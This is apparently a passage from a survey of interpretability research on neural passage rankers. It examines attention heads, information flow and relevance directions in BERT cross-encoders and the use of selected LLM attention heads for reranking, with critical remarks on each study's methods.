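| Irrelevant text added | – | only weak effects | – |
| Up to ten more copies added | – | – | 0.9, 1.6 (mostly positive); 1.0, 1.9 (negative) |

Both groups confirmed that information about the extra word moves to [CLS] in the last two layers. Savolainen and colleagues found the same movement in Spanish and Chinese, even though no heads stood out. They suggest that the model, which was pre-trained on English, has no clear attention patterns for other languages.

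Van Marken and Petcu found that the original code had put the filler word in the wrong place. With the filler in the position the paper describes, head 3.8 dropped out and the added word itself became more important relative to earlier copies. They also found a simpler explanation for the failed removal experiment. Only about a tenth of the passages contained the term to be removed, so most pairs were identical and the impact formula divided by a number close to zero. The result therefore doesn't support the idea that the heads only amplify relevance.

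The three heads help when the extra word comes at the end of the passage but hurt when it comes at the start. This is a more serious problem for the claim that they track term frequency, because a head that does so should help wherever the word appears. Nobody has explained why their function depends on position.

The evidence on the other axioms (rules that a good ranking function should obey) is weaker. TAS-B often breaks them. Savolainen and colleagues could not reliably lower its scores with one irrelevant word, so they doubled the passage length by repeating "guantanamo", using padding in the baseline. The effect then appeared only at [CLS], where information about the whole passage ends up anyway. Van Marken and Petcu appended one to ten copies of a query term and measured the effect of adding one more. The extra copy lowered the score in 8% of pairs at first and in 39% at ten copies.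 They excluded those pairs.

In the remaining pairs, the impact of the four heads grew logarithmically with the number of copies, which van Marken and Petcu take as a sign of saturation. But the curve is based on only the first five values. The impact is also expressed as a share of the score difference, which shrinks with each copy, so the impact can grow even if the heads' real effect stays the same.

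*MechIR* (Parry, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a Python package that makes such tests easier to repeat on other models. It builds the pairs and patches layers or heads in both bi-encoders and cross-encoders. Its first version did not include path patching. In a demonstration, the team added query terms to passages from a sample of 1,000 TREC-DL texts. Several heads in the cross-encoder responded consistently, most of them in the final layers, but the response in the bi-encoder was diffuse and no single head stood out. The bi-encoder result is hard to reconcile with the small group of heads found in TAS-B, though the selection of queries in the TAS-B experiments may partly explain the difference.

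### Heads and a direction

The circuit in MiniLM consists of 19 attention heads and one direction in the embedding space, so it contains no neurons in the sense of feed-forward hidden units. Lu and colleagues left the feed-forward layers for later research, apart from checking that they contribute little to the matching heads' input. Their study therefore provides no evidence for or against relevance neurons in MiniLM. Some of the unexplained third of the scores may well depend on such neurons.

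The rarity direction is a weighted mixture of all 384 coordinates of a token vector, so it is not a neuron even under the wider definition. Switching off one coordinate would remove only part of it, along with parts of many other signals, so a search that scores one unit at a time could miss it.

It is also doubtful that the heads are dedicated to relevance. Matching heads link a word to copies of it and related words, both within and between the query and the passage. Lu and colleagues note in their preprint that language models use similar "duplicate token heads" in several other tasks. A paraphrase detector could use the same heads. The four scoring heads are more likely to be dedicated to relevance because they combine the matches just before the final score, but Lu and colleagues did not test them on a control task.

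## Attention patterns and information flow in three cross-encoders

Path patching takes too much computation to repeat on three models and ten datasets, so Vast and colleagues instead looked for matching heads by comparing each head's attention on relevant and non-relevant passages, without changing anything in the model. They also tested which parts of the input need to exchange information, and at which layer relevant passages become distinguishable from the rest.

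### Comparing a head's attention across passages

An attention head gives every token a row of weights that add up to 1 over the whole input. Let $p(Q_i\leftarrow D_j)$ be the weight that query token $i$ gives to passage token $j$. If a head matches words, one of these weights should be large when the passage contains a match. Vast and colleagues took the largest weight for each of the $n$ query tokens and averaged them. They also computed the entropy, which is low when a row concentrates its weight on a few tokens:

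$$M_r=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j\,p(Q_i\leftarrow D_j),\qquad E_r=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_j p(Q_i\leftarrow D_j)\,\log p(Q_i\leftarrow D_j)$$

The index $r$ is 1 for relevant passages, 0 for hard negatives and −1 for passages drawn at random. For every head, the researchers calculated the median differences $M_1-M_{-1}$ and $M_1-M_0$, and did the same for the entropy. They repeated this for the attention weights from passage tokens to query tokens.

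Take the query tokens "lentils" and "fridge" and the four-word passage "refrigerated lentils last days". A matching head might have these weights:

| | refrigerated | lentils | last | days | Rest of the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lentils | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| fridge | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

The largest weights are 0.70 and 0.40, so $M_1$ is 0.55, and the entropy $E_1$ is 1.60 (with natural logarithms). Suppose the same head gives every word in a four-word passage about the Danube a weight of 0.20. Then $M_{-1}$ is 0.20 and $E_{-1}$ is 2.58. The maximum is 0.35 higher on the relevant passage and the entropy is 0.98 lower, which is the pattern Vast and colleagues look for in a matching head.

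A third number measures the share of a token's attention to the passage that goes to copies of the same token, which separates exact matches from the rest. For "lentils" this share is 0.70/0.85, or 82%. For "fridge" it is zero, because "refrigerated" is a different token.

The attention weights on the passage do not add up to 1, so the entropy $E_r$ depends on both how much attention the passage receives and how evenly the head spreads it. Heads often put their attention on [SEP] when their function does not apply to the input. If this head gave [SEP] 0.80 on the Danube passage and each word only 0.05, $E_{-1}$ would be 1.20. The entropy difference would then be +0.40 and no longer fit the pattern, although the head would distinguish the two passages even better. Dividing each row by its total over the passage would avoid this problem.

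### Heads for exact and semantic matches

All three models have heads that attend much more strongly between query and passage when the passage is relevant. Most of these heads attend in both directions, from query tokens to the passage and from passage tokens to the query. The table gives the clearest examples.

| | MiniLM | MonoBERT-base | MonoBERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical tokens | 4.9, 7.9 | 3.0, 4.3 | 11.13, 15.13 |
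| Different tokens | 9.2 | 8.2, 9.9 | 15.9, 17.9 |
| Layers with matching heads | 1 to 10 | 1 to 10 | mostly 9 to 23 |
| Still distinctive against hard negatives | 4.9, 7.9 | 4.3, 8.2 | neither 11.13 nor 15.13 |

Heads for exact matches tend to sit in earlier layers than heads for semantic matches. *Understanding Matching Mechanisms in Cross-Encoders* (Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues, 2025) reported this order in MonoBERT on the TREC-DL data, and the 2026 study found it in all three models, in and out of domain. The order makes sense because a model can compare two copies of a word immediately but needs some context to match different words with the same meaning. The division isn't clean, though, since heads 15.13 and 15.9 in MonoBERT-large are of different types but sit in the same layer.

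The second group is also broader than the label "semantic" suggests. It covers every match between tokens that are not identical, so a match between "lentil" and "lentils" may count as semantic. Vast and colleagues acknowledge that their method therefore underestimates lexical matching.

The last row of the table bears most directly on whether there are dedicated heads. Any head that links copies of a word will separate relevant passages from random ones, but hard negatives also share words with the query. Against hard negatives, the differences shrink in all three models, and the two leading heads of MonoBERT-large look like any others. Vast and colleagues conclude that lexical similarity misleads these heads, which could also be described as matching words rather than detecting relevance.

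The heads of MiniLM and MonoBERT-base that pass this stricter comparison are better candidates, but the comparison has limitations. Relevant passages may contain more of the query's words than hard negatives do, and the study did not match the two groups on this overlap. It also included only passages for which the model's prediction matched the label, which excludes hard negatives that the model classified as relevant. FiQA and BioASQ have no passages judged non-relevant, so their hard negatives are unjudged BM25 results, some of which may be relevant.

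The researchers also asked how a head finds a match. They treat each token's vector as a part common to all query tokens ($\bar q$) or all passage tokens ($\bar d$), plus a part for the token's own meaning ($x_i$ or $y_j$). With $W=W_Q^{\top}W_K$, the attention score before scaling and softmax is roughly

$$(\bar q+x_i)^{\top}W(\bar d+y_j)\approx \bar q^{\top}W\bar d+x_i^{\top}W y_j$$

The first term can increase the head's attention between query and passage tokens, and the second can increase it between tokens with similar meanings. Vast and colleagues measured the second effect by summing $\sigma_k\,u_k\cdot v_k$ over the singular value decomposition of $W$, which gives the trace of $W$. A positive trace means that, averaged over random vectors, the head scores a vector higher when it is paired with itself than with an unrelated vector. The matching heads tend to have both properties,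 but not all do. The approximation also drops the term $\bar q^{\top}Wy_j$, which would draw attention to certain passage words whatever the query is.

### Learning which transfers the model can do without

Attention weights show where a head looks, not whether the prediction depends on it. The information bottleneck tests this for all heads at once. Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *How Does BERT Rerank Passages?*, had used it on MonoBERT's token vectors. They mixed each coordinate with noise and learned how much noise the model could tolerate:

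$$T=\mu\odot X+(1-\mu)\odot\epsilon$$

Here $X$ is the original vector, $\epsilon$ is noise, and $\mu$ contains a number between 0 and 1 for each coordinate.

Vast and colleagues applied the idea to attention. They divided the input into five parts: [CLS], the query, the first [SEP], the passage and the second [SEP]. Information can move from each part to each part, which gives 25 routes per head. Each route has its own $\mu$, which multiplies the corresponding block of attention weights. The reranker itself stays frozen, and training changes only the numbers $\alpha$ that determine the masks:

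$$L=\frac1N\lVert z-z_\mu\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{\ell,h}\lVert\sigma(\alpha^{h,\ell})\rVert_1$$

The first term penalises any difference between the scores with and without the masks, and the second penalises open routes. After training on MS MARCO, the researchers kept every route above a threshold and closed the others.

| | MiniLM | MonoBERT-base | MonoBERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes in the model | 3,600 | 3,600 | 9,600 |
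| Share kept | 9% | 15% | 21% |
| Mean nDCG@10, intact | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Mean nDCG@10, masked | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

About 320 routes in MiniLM, together with the unmasked feed-forward layers, were enough to keep the ranking almost intact. None of the losses on individual datasets was significant, but MiniLM lost 0.02 or 0.03 on each of the four TREC-DL sets, and losses of that size can easily fail to reach significance on test sets of about fifty queries.

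The masks show that the routes they keep are enough to preserve the predictions, but not that those routes are necessary. A different set might have worked equally well, particularly in MonoBERT-large, which shows signs of redundancy. The researchers picked the thresholds by hand and used the same training settings for all three models.

### Blocking attention between parts of the input

The second test of information flow is an ablation. Vast and colleagues set all the attention weights on a route to zero, in every head, from the first layer up to some layer $\ell$, and measured the ranking. Raising $\ell$ shows the layer at which the model starts to depend on the route.

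The 2025 study blocked MonoBERT's routes one at a time. The intact model scored 0.81 on nDCG@10, and a random ordering scored 0.48.

| Receiving tokens | Query blocked | Passage blocked | Everything blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| Query | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Passage | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

The only route that is hard to replace is the one that gives passage tokens context from the rest of the passage. Blocking either direction between query and passage lowers performance by at most 0.02. This small drop does not show that comparing the two is unimportant, because information can still flow in the other direction.

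The 2026 study therefore blocked several routes together. When query and passage tokens could receive no information from either text, all three models ranked passages no better than chance in domain. Out of domain, the two MonoBERTs kept some of their performance, presumably because [CLS] still received information from both texts. When the study blocked only the flow of information between passage tokens, performance began to fall at about layer 7 in MiniLM and layer 9 in MonoBERT-large, and earlier in MonoBERT-base. Performance stayed well above chance even when this flow was blocked in every layer, so the models do not depend on semantic matches alone.

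Blocking all information flow into [CLS] eventually reduces all three models to chance, but performance starts to drop only when the block reaches the last few layers, especially in MiniLM and MonoBERT-base. Until then, the later layers can still supply whatever [CLS] missed earlier.

### The stages of a relevance prediction

The masks, the ablations and the NIG scores for each route suggest the same sequence in the three models:

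1. In the early and middle layers, query and passage tokens take in context from their own text and exchange information with each other. Lexical matching happens here, followed by semantic matching.
2. In later layers, information gathers in the query tokens. The masks place this in layers 8 and 9 of MiniLM and layers 9 and 10 of MonoBERT-base.
3. In the last layers, the information moves to [CLS]. In MiniLM it comes mostly from the query tokens, while in the MonoBERTs it comes from both query and passage.

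The circuit that path patching found in MiniLM has the same order: matching heads, then query contextualization heads, then scoring heads.

This account revises the one in *An Analysis of BERT in Document Ranking* (Zhan, Mao and colleagues, 2020), which proposed that BERT first processes query and passage separately, then lets them interact, and finally relies on the resulting high-level representation. In the newer experiments, query and passage exchange information from the early layers on, while the model is still contextualising them, so matching begins with words that have hardly any context yet. The newer account also adds a step in which the query tokens collect information before it reaches [CLS].

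The third correction is less clear because Vast and colleagues describe the earlier conclusion about direction in two ways. In their literature review, they write that Zhan and colleagues stress transfers from passage to query and doubt the reverse. In their summary of results, they present the finding that passage-to-query transfers are "equally important" as contradicting the same study. The table above suggests that either direction can largely replace the other, which makes any ranking of the two hard to defend.

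An older disagreement, over whether passage tokens depend on the query, has a similar solution. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Behaviors of BERT in Ranking*, described BERT as a strong matching model that prefers semantic matches between paraphrases, which implies that they do. Zhan and colleagues considered passage tokens largely independent of the query. Lu and colleagues suggest that each side was right about different layers, because passage tokens first acquire a query-specific signal that later moves to the query tokens.

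Vast and colleagues also designed a cross-encoder that keeps only the routes these stages need, and they report that it is much faster and ranks better out of domain. This supports the account, although a model trained without the other routes may have learned to compensate for their absence.

### Do the methods agree on the heads?

Eight of MiniLM's top ten heads by NIG are matching heads in the patching study. Ten heads drawn at random from the 144 would include about one of the 13 matching heads, so chance cannot explain the overlap. The attention comparison provides a third check, and it also covers the two MonoBERTs, where nobody has traced a circuit. The table splits each model's top ten heads by whether they stood out in that comparison.

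| | MiniLM | MonoBERT-base | MonoBERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stood out | 4.9, 1.7, 2.1, 5.7, 7.9, 5.9 | 3.0, 2.6, 10.3, 9.11 | 15.13, 9.0, 11.13, 11.12, 14.5 |
| Did not stand out | 6.5, 3.1, 2.10, 7.1 | 1.7, 0.9, 0.10, 1.6, 9.5, 0.4 | 1.9, 16.1, 22.4, 10.10, 2.0 |

In MiniLM, all three methods select the same six heads. Patching also accounts for heads 6.5 and 3.1, leaving 2.10 and 7.1 unexplained. The MonoBERTs are much less well understood. Half or more of their top heads have no known role, including head 1.9, which has the highest score in MonoBERT-large. Heads 10.3 and 9.11, two of the four that stood out in MonoBERT-base, did so because their passage tokens attend more to the query when the passage is not relevant, rather than when it is.

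The learned masks provide some further support because they kept a route between query and passage in most of each model's top ten heads. If the masks had kept the same number of routes at random, about 17% of MiniLM's heads and 38% of MonoBERT-large's would have such a route, so the result is weaker evidence for MonoBERT-large. The comparison is rough because some kinds of route survive more often than others.

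The two methods overlap on eight heads and agree on where MiniLM matches words, but they disagree on which heads turn the matches into a score. The NIG top ten includes neither of the two query contextualization heads from the patching study and none of the four scoring heads, which affect MiniLM's score most directly. One possible reason is that Vast and colleagues compute a head's NIG score from its attention weights. In three of the scoring heads, those weights depend strongly on how rare the query words are, while the value vectors carry the information about matches.

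### Does MiniLM look for signs of non-relevance?

Vast and colleagues propose that MiniLM detects evidence that a passage is not relevant and predicts "relevant" when it finds none, whereas the MonoBERTs collect evidence that a passage is relevant.

The idea came from an ablation in which the researchers blocked everything that flows into MiniLM's [CLS] token except what [CLS] takes from itself. The model kept about 80% of its original ranking performance, which was unexpected because [CLS] could no longer receive anything from the text. Random orderings score about a third as high as the intact model.

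The explanation is an information leak, which the researchers acknowledge. They set the attention weights to zero after the softmax, so the blocked tokens had already affected the weight that was left:

$$\alpha_{\mathrm{CLS}\leftarrow\mathrm{CLS}}=\frac{e^{s_{\mathrm{CLS}}}}{e^{s_{\mathrm{CLS}}}+\sum_{i\ne\mathrm{CLS}}e^{s_i}}$$

This weight might be 0.7 if the rest of the input attracts little attention and 0.4 if it attracts a lot. The blocking leaves either value unchanged, so the weight still carries information about the passage into [CLS]. Blocking the tokens before the softmax would prevent this leak because the weight would always be 1. The same leak may explain why MiniLM and MonoBERT-base stayed above chance when only the query and passage were blocked from sending information to [CLS]. Vast and colleagues attribute that result to relevance information stored in the special tokens.

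They then varied this weight directly, using one query and one unrelated passage from MS MARCO. They set all other attention weights to zero and raised the weight of [CLS] on itself from 0 to 1. MiniLM's predicted probability of relevance rose with the weight (correlation 0.92). The correlation was 0.73 for MonoBERT-base, whose curve also changed direction, and 0.14 for MonoBERT-large. In normal operation, a high weight means that [CLS] takes little information from the text. The researchers infer that MiniLM predicts a higher probability of relevance when it detects no evidence against relevance.

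Testing more than one pair would not have helped, because every pair should produce the same curve. [CLS] starts from the same vector for every input, and the feed-forward layers process each token separately, so nothing from the query or the passage can reach [CLS] when all other attention weights are zero. The correlation of 0.92 therefore measures how straight the curve is in an artificial state that never occurs in use, not how attention relates to relevance across passages.

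Vast and colleagues trained a second MiniLM with harder negatives, and it predicted "relevant" at every value of the weight. They suggest that this model relies even more on signs of non-relevance. But its predictions may equally be an accident of how the classifier handles input it was never trained on.

On real passages, MiniLM's heads 3.8 and 9.9 attend more between query and passage when the passage is not relevant. Heads 9.10 and 10.11 do the same from query tokens to passage tokens. These heads showed the same pattern in and out of domain. MonoBERT-base has such heads only for attention from passage tokens to query tokens, and MonoBERT-large does not seem to have any.

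The patching results fit the hypothesis less well. MiniLM's scores for passages with an extra query term fell sharply when Lu and colleagues replaced the matching heads' activations with mean values. Matches evidently raise a passage's score, so MiniLM does not simply treat a passage as relevant until something contradicts it. It may well use evidence both for and against relevance. A more informative test would measure the natural weight of [CLS] on itself over thousands of passages and compare it with the passages' scores. The leak suggests that this weight carries a good deal of information about the ranking.

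### Relevance as a direction

The remaining experiments test when token vectors begin to differ between relevant and non-relevant passages. In the simplest one, Vast and colleagues applied each model's final classifier to the [CLS] vector of every layer. The output was almost the same for all passages up to layer 7 in MiniLM and up to layer 18 in MonoBERT-large. MonoBERT-base began moving toward its final output at about layer 3. In the ablations, cutting off [CLS] in the early layers did little harm, which suggests that this early information is not needed.

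The final classifier is a poor instrument for earlier layers because its training covered only the last one. The researchers therefore also used linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which finds the direction $w$ along which the groups are furthest apart relative to the spread within them:

$$w=\arg\max_w\frac{w^{\top}S_B\,w}{w^{\top}S_W\,w}$$

$S_B$ describes the variation between the groups' means and $S_W$ the variation within groups. They ran the analysis on [CLS], on each of the first six query tokens and on the average passage token. In every layer, they examined the vectors after attention, the feed-forward output, and the vectors after the feed-forward step. They then measured how well a projection onto one or two such directions classified passages as relevant, hard negatives or random.

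In MiniLM, accuracy rose from layer to layer in every part of the input. In MonoBERT-large it rose mainly in [CLS], and MonoBERT-base was in between. Vast and colleagues conclude that MiniLM refines its evidence in the query and passage tokens before passing it on, while MonoBERT-large moves less refined signals into [CLS] and refines them there. Hard negatives were more difficult to separate from relevant passages than random negatives were, and accuracy rose later for hard negatives and for out-of-domain data.

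These accuracies should be treated with some caution. The method weights every example by the model's predicted probability minus 0.5, so the directions partly reflect the model's prediction as well as the human label. The description mentions no separate test data, and a direction fitted in up to 1,024 dimensions can separate a limited sample partly by chance. LDA also shows only that the information is present. Vast and colleagues avoided probing, which trains a classifier on a model's internal vectors, because its results are hard to link to mechanisms, and the same objection applies here.

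Still, the result matters for the search for relevance neurons, because a network can represent relevance clearly along a direction even if no single neuron represents it clearly. Suppose that relevant and non-relevant passages differ by an average of 2 along a direction that weights all 384 coordinates of a MiniLM vector equally, and that each coordinate has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. With equal numbers of both kinds of passage, projecting onto this direction classifies 84% of them correctly. On any one coordinate, the average difference is only $2/\sqrt{384}\approx0.10$ and the accuracy is 52%, and removing that coordinate would barely affect the projection's accuracy.

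The same can happen with feed-forward neurons. Ignoring layer normalisation, hidden unit $k$ moves the token's vector along $w$ by $a_k\,(w\cdot w^{\mathrm{out}}_k)$. If thousands of units each contributed a little, a method that ranks units one by one would still return a top 1%, but small changes in the data could put different units on the list, and removing the listed units would do limited damage. The weak effect of removing MonoBERT-large's shared neurons is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

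A model can have both a relevance direction and dedicated relevance neurons. Even if a single neuron produced the whole relevance signal, LDA would find a direction. The classifier also needs such a direction in the last [CLS] vector, so LDA should find one there. To test whether the signal comes from a few neurons, one could calculate $a_k\,(w\cdot w^{\mathrm{out}}_k)$ for every unit and see whether a few units account for most of the total. One could then remove the direction from the token vectors and compare the damage with that from removing the top neurons. Vast and colleagues did not carry out either analysis.

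## Ranking with a few selected heads of a large language model

Cross-encoders learn to output a relevance score. A general-purpose large language model (LLM) has no such output, but some of its attention heads attend more to relevant passages than to other text. Researchers can rank passages by those attention weights without training. Good rankings from a few heads would suggest that a small group of components can be enough for ranking.

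### From attention weights to a ranking

In-Context Re-ranking (ICR), a method by Chen, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su, puts all the candidate passages into one prompt and the query after them. The query has to come last because a token in these models can attend only to earlier tokens. A single run then gives the attention of every head from the query to each passage. For head $h$, passage $d_i$ scores

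$$s^h(q,d_i)=\frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{t\in q}\sum_{j\in d_i}\alpha^h_{tj}$$

where $\alpha^h_{tj}$ is the weight that query token $t$ gives to passage token $j$. ICR adds up these scores over all heads and sorts the passages by the total.

Long passages have an advantage because they have more tokens to attend to. ICR therefore runs the model again with "N/A" in place of the query and subtracts the second score from the first. Suppose the answer about cooked lentils scores 0.25 and a longer passage about dry lentils scores 0.30. If their scores with "N/A" are 0.05 and 0.20, the corrected scores are 0.20 and 0.10, so the answer ranks first.

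The correction only partly solves the problem. Tran, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*, collected over 4,000 examples in which the relevant passage was at most a fifth as long as the longest irrelevant one. With all heads of Llama-3.1-8B, the relevant passage outscored the long one in 31% of cases before the correction and in 59% after it.

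### What good ranking by a few heads shows

Ranking with selected heads tests whether their attention weights alone contain enough information to sort the passages, whereas an ablation tests whether the model needs those heads. Eight heads may rank well even if removing all eight would not make the model rank worse.

Good ranking also shows that the selected heads are sufficient only in a weaker sense than in the skill-neuron experiment on RoBERTa. That experiment froze most of the other neurons, whereas here the whole network runs and the selected heads receive input from all the layers below them. The researchers also calculate the ranking themselves, and the model may not rely on these heads at all when prompted to rank the passages in words.

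### Query-focused retrieval heads

Wu and colleagues had already found "retrieval heads" using a test in which the model must repeat a sentence hidden in a long text. They scored each head by the share of the answer's tokens that it copies. A head counts as copying a token if it attends most to that token when the model writes it. This rule can miss heads that find a relevant passage without copying from it.

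Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, scored heads by their attention to relevant passages instead:

$$S_{\mathrm{QR}}(h)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(q,D^+)\in T}\;\sum_{d\in D^+}s^h(q,d)$$

Here $T$ is a set of example queries, each with its relevant passages $D^+$. For the ranking tests, Zhang and colleagues used 128 queries from Natural Questions and kept the 16 best heads of each model, or 32 in the largest one. They then reranked 200 BM25 results per query on eleven BEIR collections. The table gives the mean nDCG@10.

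| Model | All heads (ICR) | Query-focused heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.461 | 0.485 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.485 | 0.497 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.428 | 0.442 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.471 | 0.501 |

BM25 scored 0.384, and a MiniLM cross-encoder, a small model trained on hundreds of thousands of search queries, scored 0.480. With the right heads, three of the four LLMs ranked slightly better than the cross-encoder.

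Zhang and colleagues also compared sets of 16 heads on shuffled passages, so that the BM25 order could not help:

| Heads used | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16 random heads | 0.375 | 0.199 |
| All heads | 0.428 | 0.226 |
| 16 copying heads | 0.434 | 0.274 |
| 16 query-focused heads | 0.475 | 0.319 |

The choice of heads clearly matters. But on the same test, randomly chosen heads scored 0.375 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.199 in Qwen, and a random ordering presumably scores no higher than 0.199. Many heads in Llama must therefore carry some information about relevance, though the selected heads carry it with less noise.

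In the study's one test of whether the model needs its query-focused heads, Zhang and colleagues switched off 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B, about 3% of all its heads. The model then almost completely failed to find a sentence hidden in a long text. Switching off 32 copying heads did much less damage, even though Wu and colleagues' rule selects those heads using the same task. The model evidently needs the query-focused heads for this task, but the test did not involve ranking.

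### The contrastive rule

A head that attends strongly to the relevant passage may attend just as strongly to the distractors. Tran and colleagues therefore scored each head by

$$S_{\mathrm{CoRe}}(h)=\frac{e^{s^h(d^+)/t}}{e^{s^h(d^+)/t}+\sum_{d^-\in D^-}e^{s^h(d^-)/t}}$$

averaged over many queries. Here $d^+$ is the relevant passage, $D^-$ are the distractors, and the temperature $t$ controls how much small differences count. The negative logarithm of this score has the same form as the InfoNCE loss used to train MonoBERT-base. The top-scoring heads are called CoRe heads, short for contrastive retrieval heads.

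Take two heads and the three lentil passages, with $t=0.1$:

| | Answer | Dry lentils | Refrigerators | Query-focused score | CoRe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head $a$ | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Head $b$ | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.72 |

The query-focused rule prefers head $a$, which ranks the wrong passage first. The contrastive rule prefers head $b$.

Tran and colleagues selected heads with 1,000 queries from Natural Questions, each with one relevant passage and 49 hard negatives. They kept eight heads per model, which is 0.8% of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B. On 15 BEIR collections, they reranked the top 40 results of a neural first search that scored 0.491 by itself:

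| Model | All heads | Query-focused heads | CoRe heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.479 | 0.489 | 0.509 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.502 | 0.513 | 0.521 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.492 | 0.486 | 0.524 |
| Granite-3.2-8B | 0.491 | 0.500 | 0.510 |

CoRe heads had the best average in every model. More than half of their gain over query-focused heads in Qwen came from two collections, Quora and ArguAna. The task in Quora is to find duplicates of a question among many near-duplicates, where penalising attention to distractors should help most.

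The temperature matters a great deal in Mistral. When $t$ is large compared with the differences in attention, the score for $k$ passages is approximately

$$S_{\mathrm{CoRe}}(h)\approx\frac1k\left(1+\frac{s^h(d^+)-\bar s^h}{t}\right)$$

where $\bar s^h$ is the head's mean attention over the passages. The rule then simply compares the relevant passage with the average one, which favours heads that give large weights to passages in general. When $t$ is very small, the average score approaches the share of queries for which the head gives the relevant passage the most attention. In Mistral, CoRe heads selected at $t=0.1$ scored 0.488, no better than query-focused heads, and those selected at $t=0.001$ scored 0.509. Tran and colleagues tuned the temperature on separate queries from Natural Questions, so the comparison is fair, but the gain in Mistral depends on that choice.

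### Under 1% of the heads

Tran and colleagues conclude that fewer than 1% of the heads account for most of the reranking performance. Their evidence is that eight heads rank better than all of them, and that adding more heads soon makes the ranking worse. On Natural Questions, Mistral ranked best with nine heads and Llama with four.

Eight heads are enough to rank by, but "account for" also suggests that little would remain without them. The study did not test this by leaving out the eight and ranking with the best of the other 1,016. The two selection rules share only three of their top eight heads in Llama and two in Mistral, yet the rankings they produce in Llama differ by just 0.008, so several small groups of heads can apparently rank nearly equally well. The rules agree much more on the top 64 heads, sharing 53 in Llama and 48 in Mistral.

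Tran and colleagues also removed the last half of the layers, which cut memory use by about 40% and running time by about 20% with almost no effect on the rankings. They see this as evidence that the middle layers do most of the relevance computation. In Llama, however, the scores could not have changed, because all eight CoRe heads are in layers 8 to 14 of 32 and later layers cannot affect attention in earlier ones. The experiment therefore does not test what the later layers would contribute if the model output its judgment in words.

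### Choosing heads for each query

A fixed set of heads may not suit every query. Tian, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Route Queries to Heads for Attention-based Re-ranking*, built RouteHead, which chooses heads for each query. They first ranked passages with each head alone and kept the 64 best heads. For each training query, they then searched this pool for the set of up to eight heads with the highest nDCG@10, adding one head at a time and then trying swaps. They trained a small network, the router, to predict these sets from the query.

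They compared RouteHead with both fixed selections on eleven BEIR collections and on BRIGHT, a benchmark whose queries require reasoning to match with their passages:

| Model | BEIR: query-focused | BEIR: CoRe | BEIR: RouteHead | BRIGHT: query-focused | BRIGHT: CoRe | BRIGHT: RouteHead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.425 | 0.369 | 0.430 | 0.126 | 0.167 | 0.172 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.486 | 0.472 | 0.496 | 0.180 | 0.186 | 0.189 |
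| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.500 | 0.475 | 0.505 | 0.181 | 0.195 | 0.198 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.442 | 0.440 | 0.449 | 0.148 | 0.159 | 0.165 |

RouteHead had the highest average in every case, but it beat the better fixed set by at most 0.010, and the paper reports no significance tests. Part of the gain may also come from the pool of heads, since Tian and colleagues selected it by ranking performance rather than by either older rule. Comparing RouteHead with the best single set from the same pool would show how much choosing heads for each query adds.

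The training targets are also less specific to the query than they seem. The router was trained on MS MARCO, where a query typically has one passage marked as relevant. The search stops as soon as one head ranks that passage first, because nDCG@10 is then 1. If twenty heads can do this, the choice among them is arbitrary and gives the router little to learn.

Tian and colleagues argue that a single set of heads does not transfer reliably across collections. The best evidence is that query-focused heads did better than CoRe heads on BEIR but worse on BRIGHT in all four models. Still, the best heads do not seem to depend strongly on the query, since the better fixed set reached 98 to 99% of RouteHead's score on BEIR, and RouteHead itself always draws on the same 64 heads. The results fit a common pool of useful heads, the best of which vary somewhat with the query, but they do not support one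 small universal set of relevance heads.

The BEIR results for CoRe heads contradict those of Tran and colleagues, who found that CoRe heads did better than query-focused heads in every model. The newer comparison omits Quora and ArguAna, where CoRe heads did especially well, but this can't fully explain the conflict. On Natural Questions, the CoRe heads of Llama-3.1-8B were 0.002 ahead of the query-focused heads in the older study and 0.046 behind in the newer one. The studies also differ in the first search and the number of passages, and Tian and colleagues do not explain the conflict.

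They also report that, in Llama-3.2-1B, using every head from the middle layers sometimes matches the specialised selections. Some of the benefit of choosing heads may therefore come from choosing the right layers.

### Patching heads in a prompted ranker

In *How role-play shapes relevance judgment in zero-shot LLM rankers*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2025) studied the model's answer, which attention-based ranking bypasses. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether a passage is relevant and compared the logits of "Yes" and "No". The prompt began with a role, such as "a capable search assistant" or "an unreliable search assistant". The wording had a large effect. With negative roles, nDCG@10 on TREC-DL 2019 ranged from 0.094 to 0.555.

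The researchers patched activations from a run with a positive role into a run with a negative one, using 100 MS MARCO queries and ten pairs of roles. The most influential head, 14.24, restored only 0.124 of the difference between the two runs at the last token of the prompt. The highest values were 0.056 at the role's tokens and 0.046 at the instruction's. Patching the query or passage tokens made hardly any difference.

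Some heads could still specialise in relevance despite these small effects, because the query and passage were the same in both runs and patching could only find heads that carry information about the role. None of the heads the experiment identified is among the same model's top eight query-focused or CoRe heads, although the two with the largest effects are in layers 13 and 14, which also contain most of the CoRe heads.

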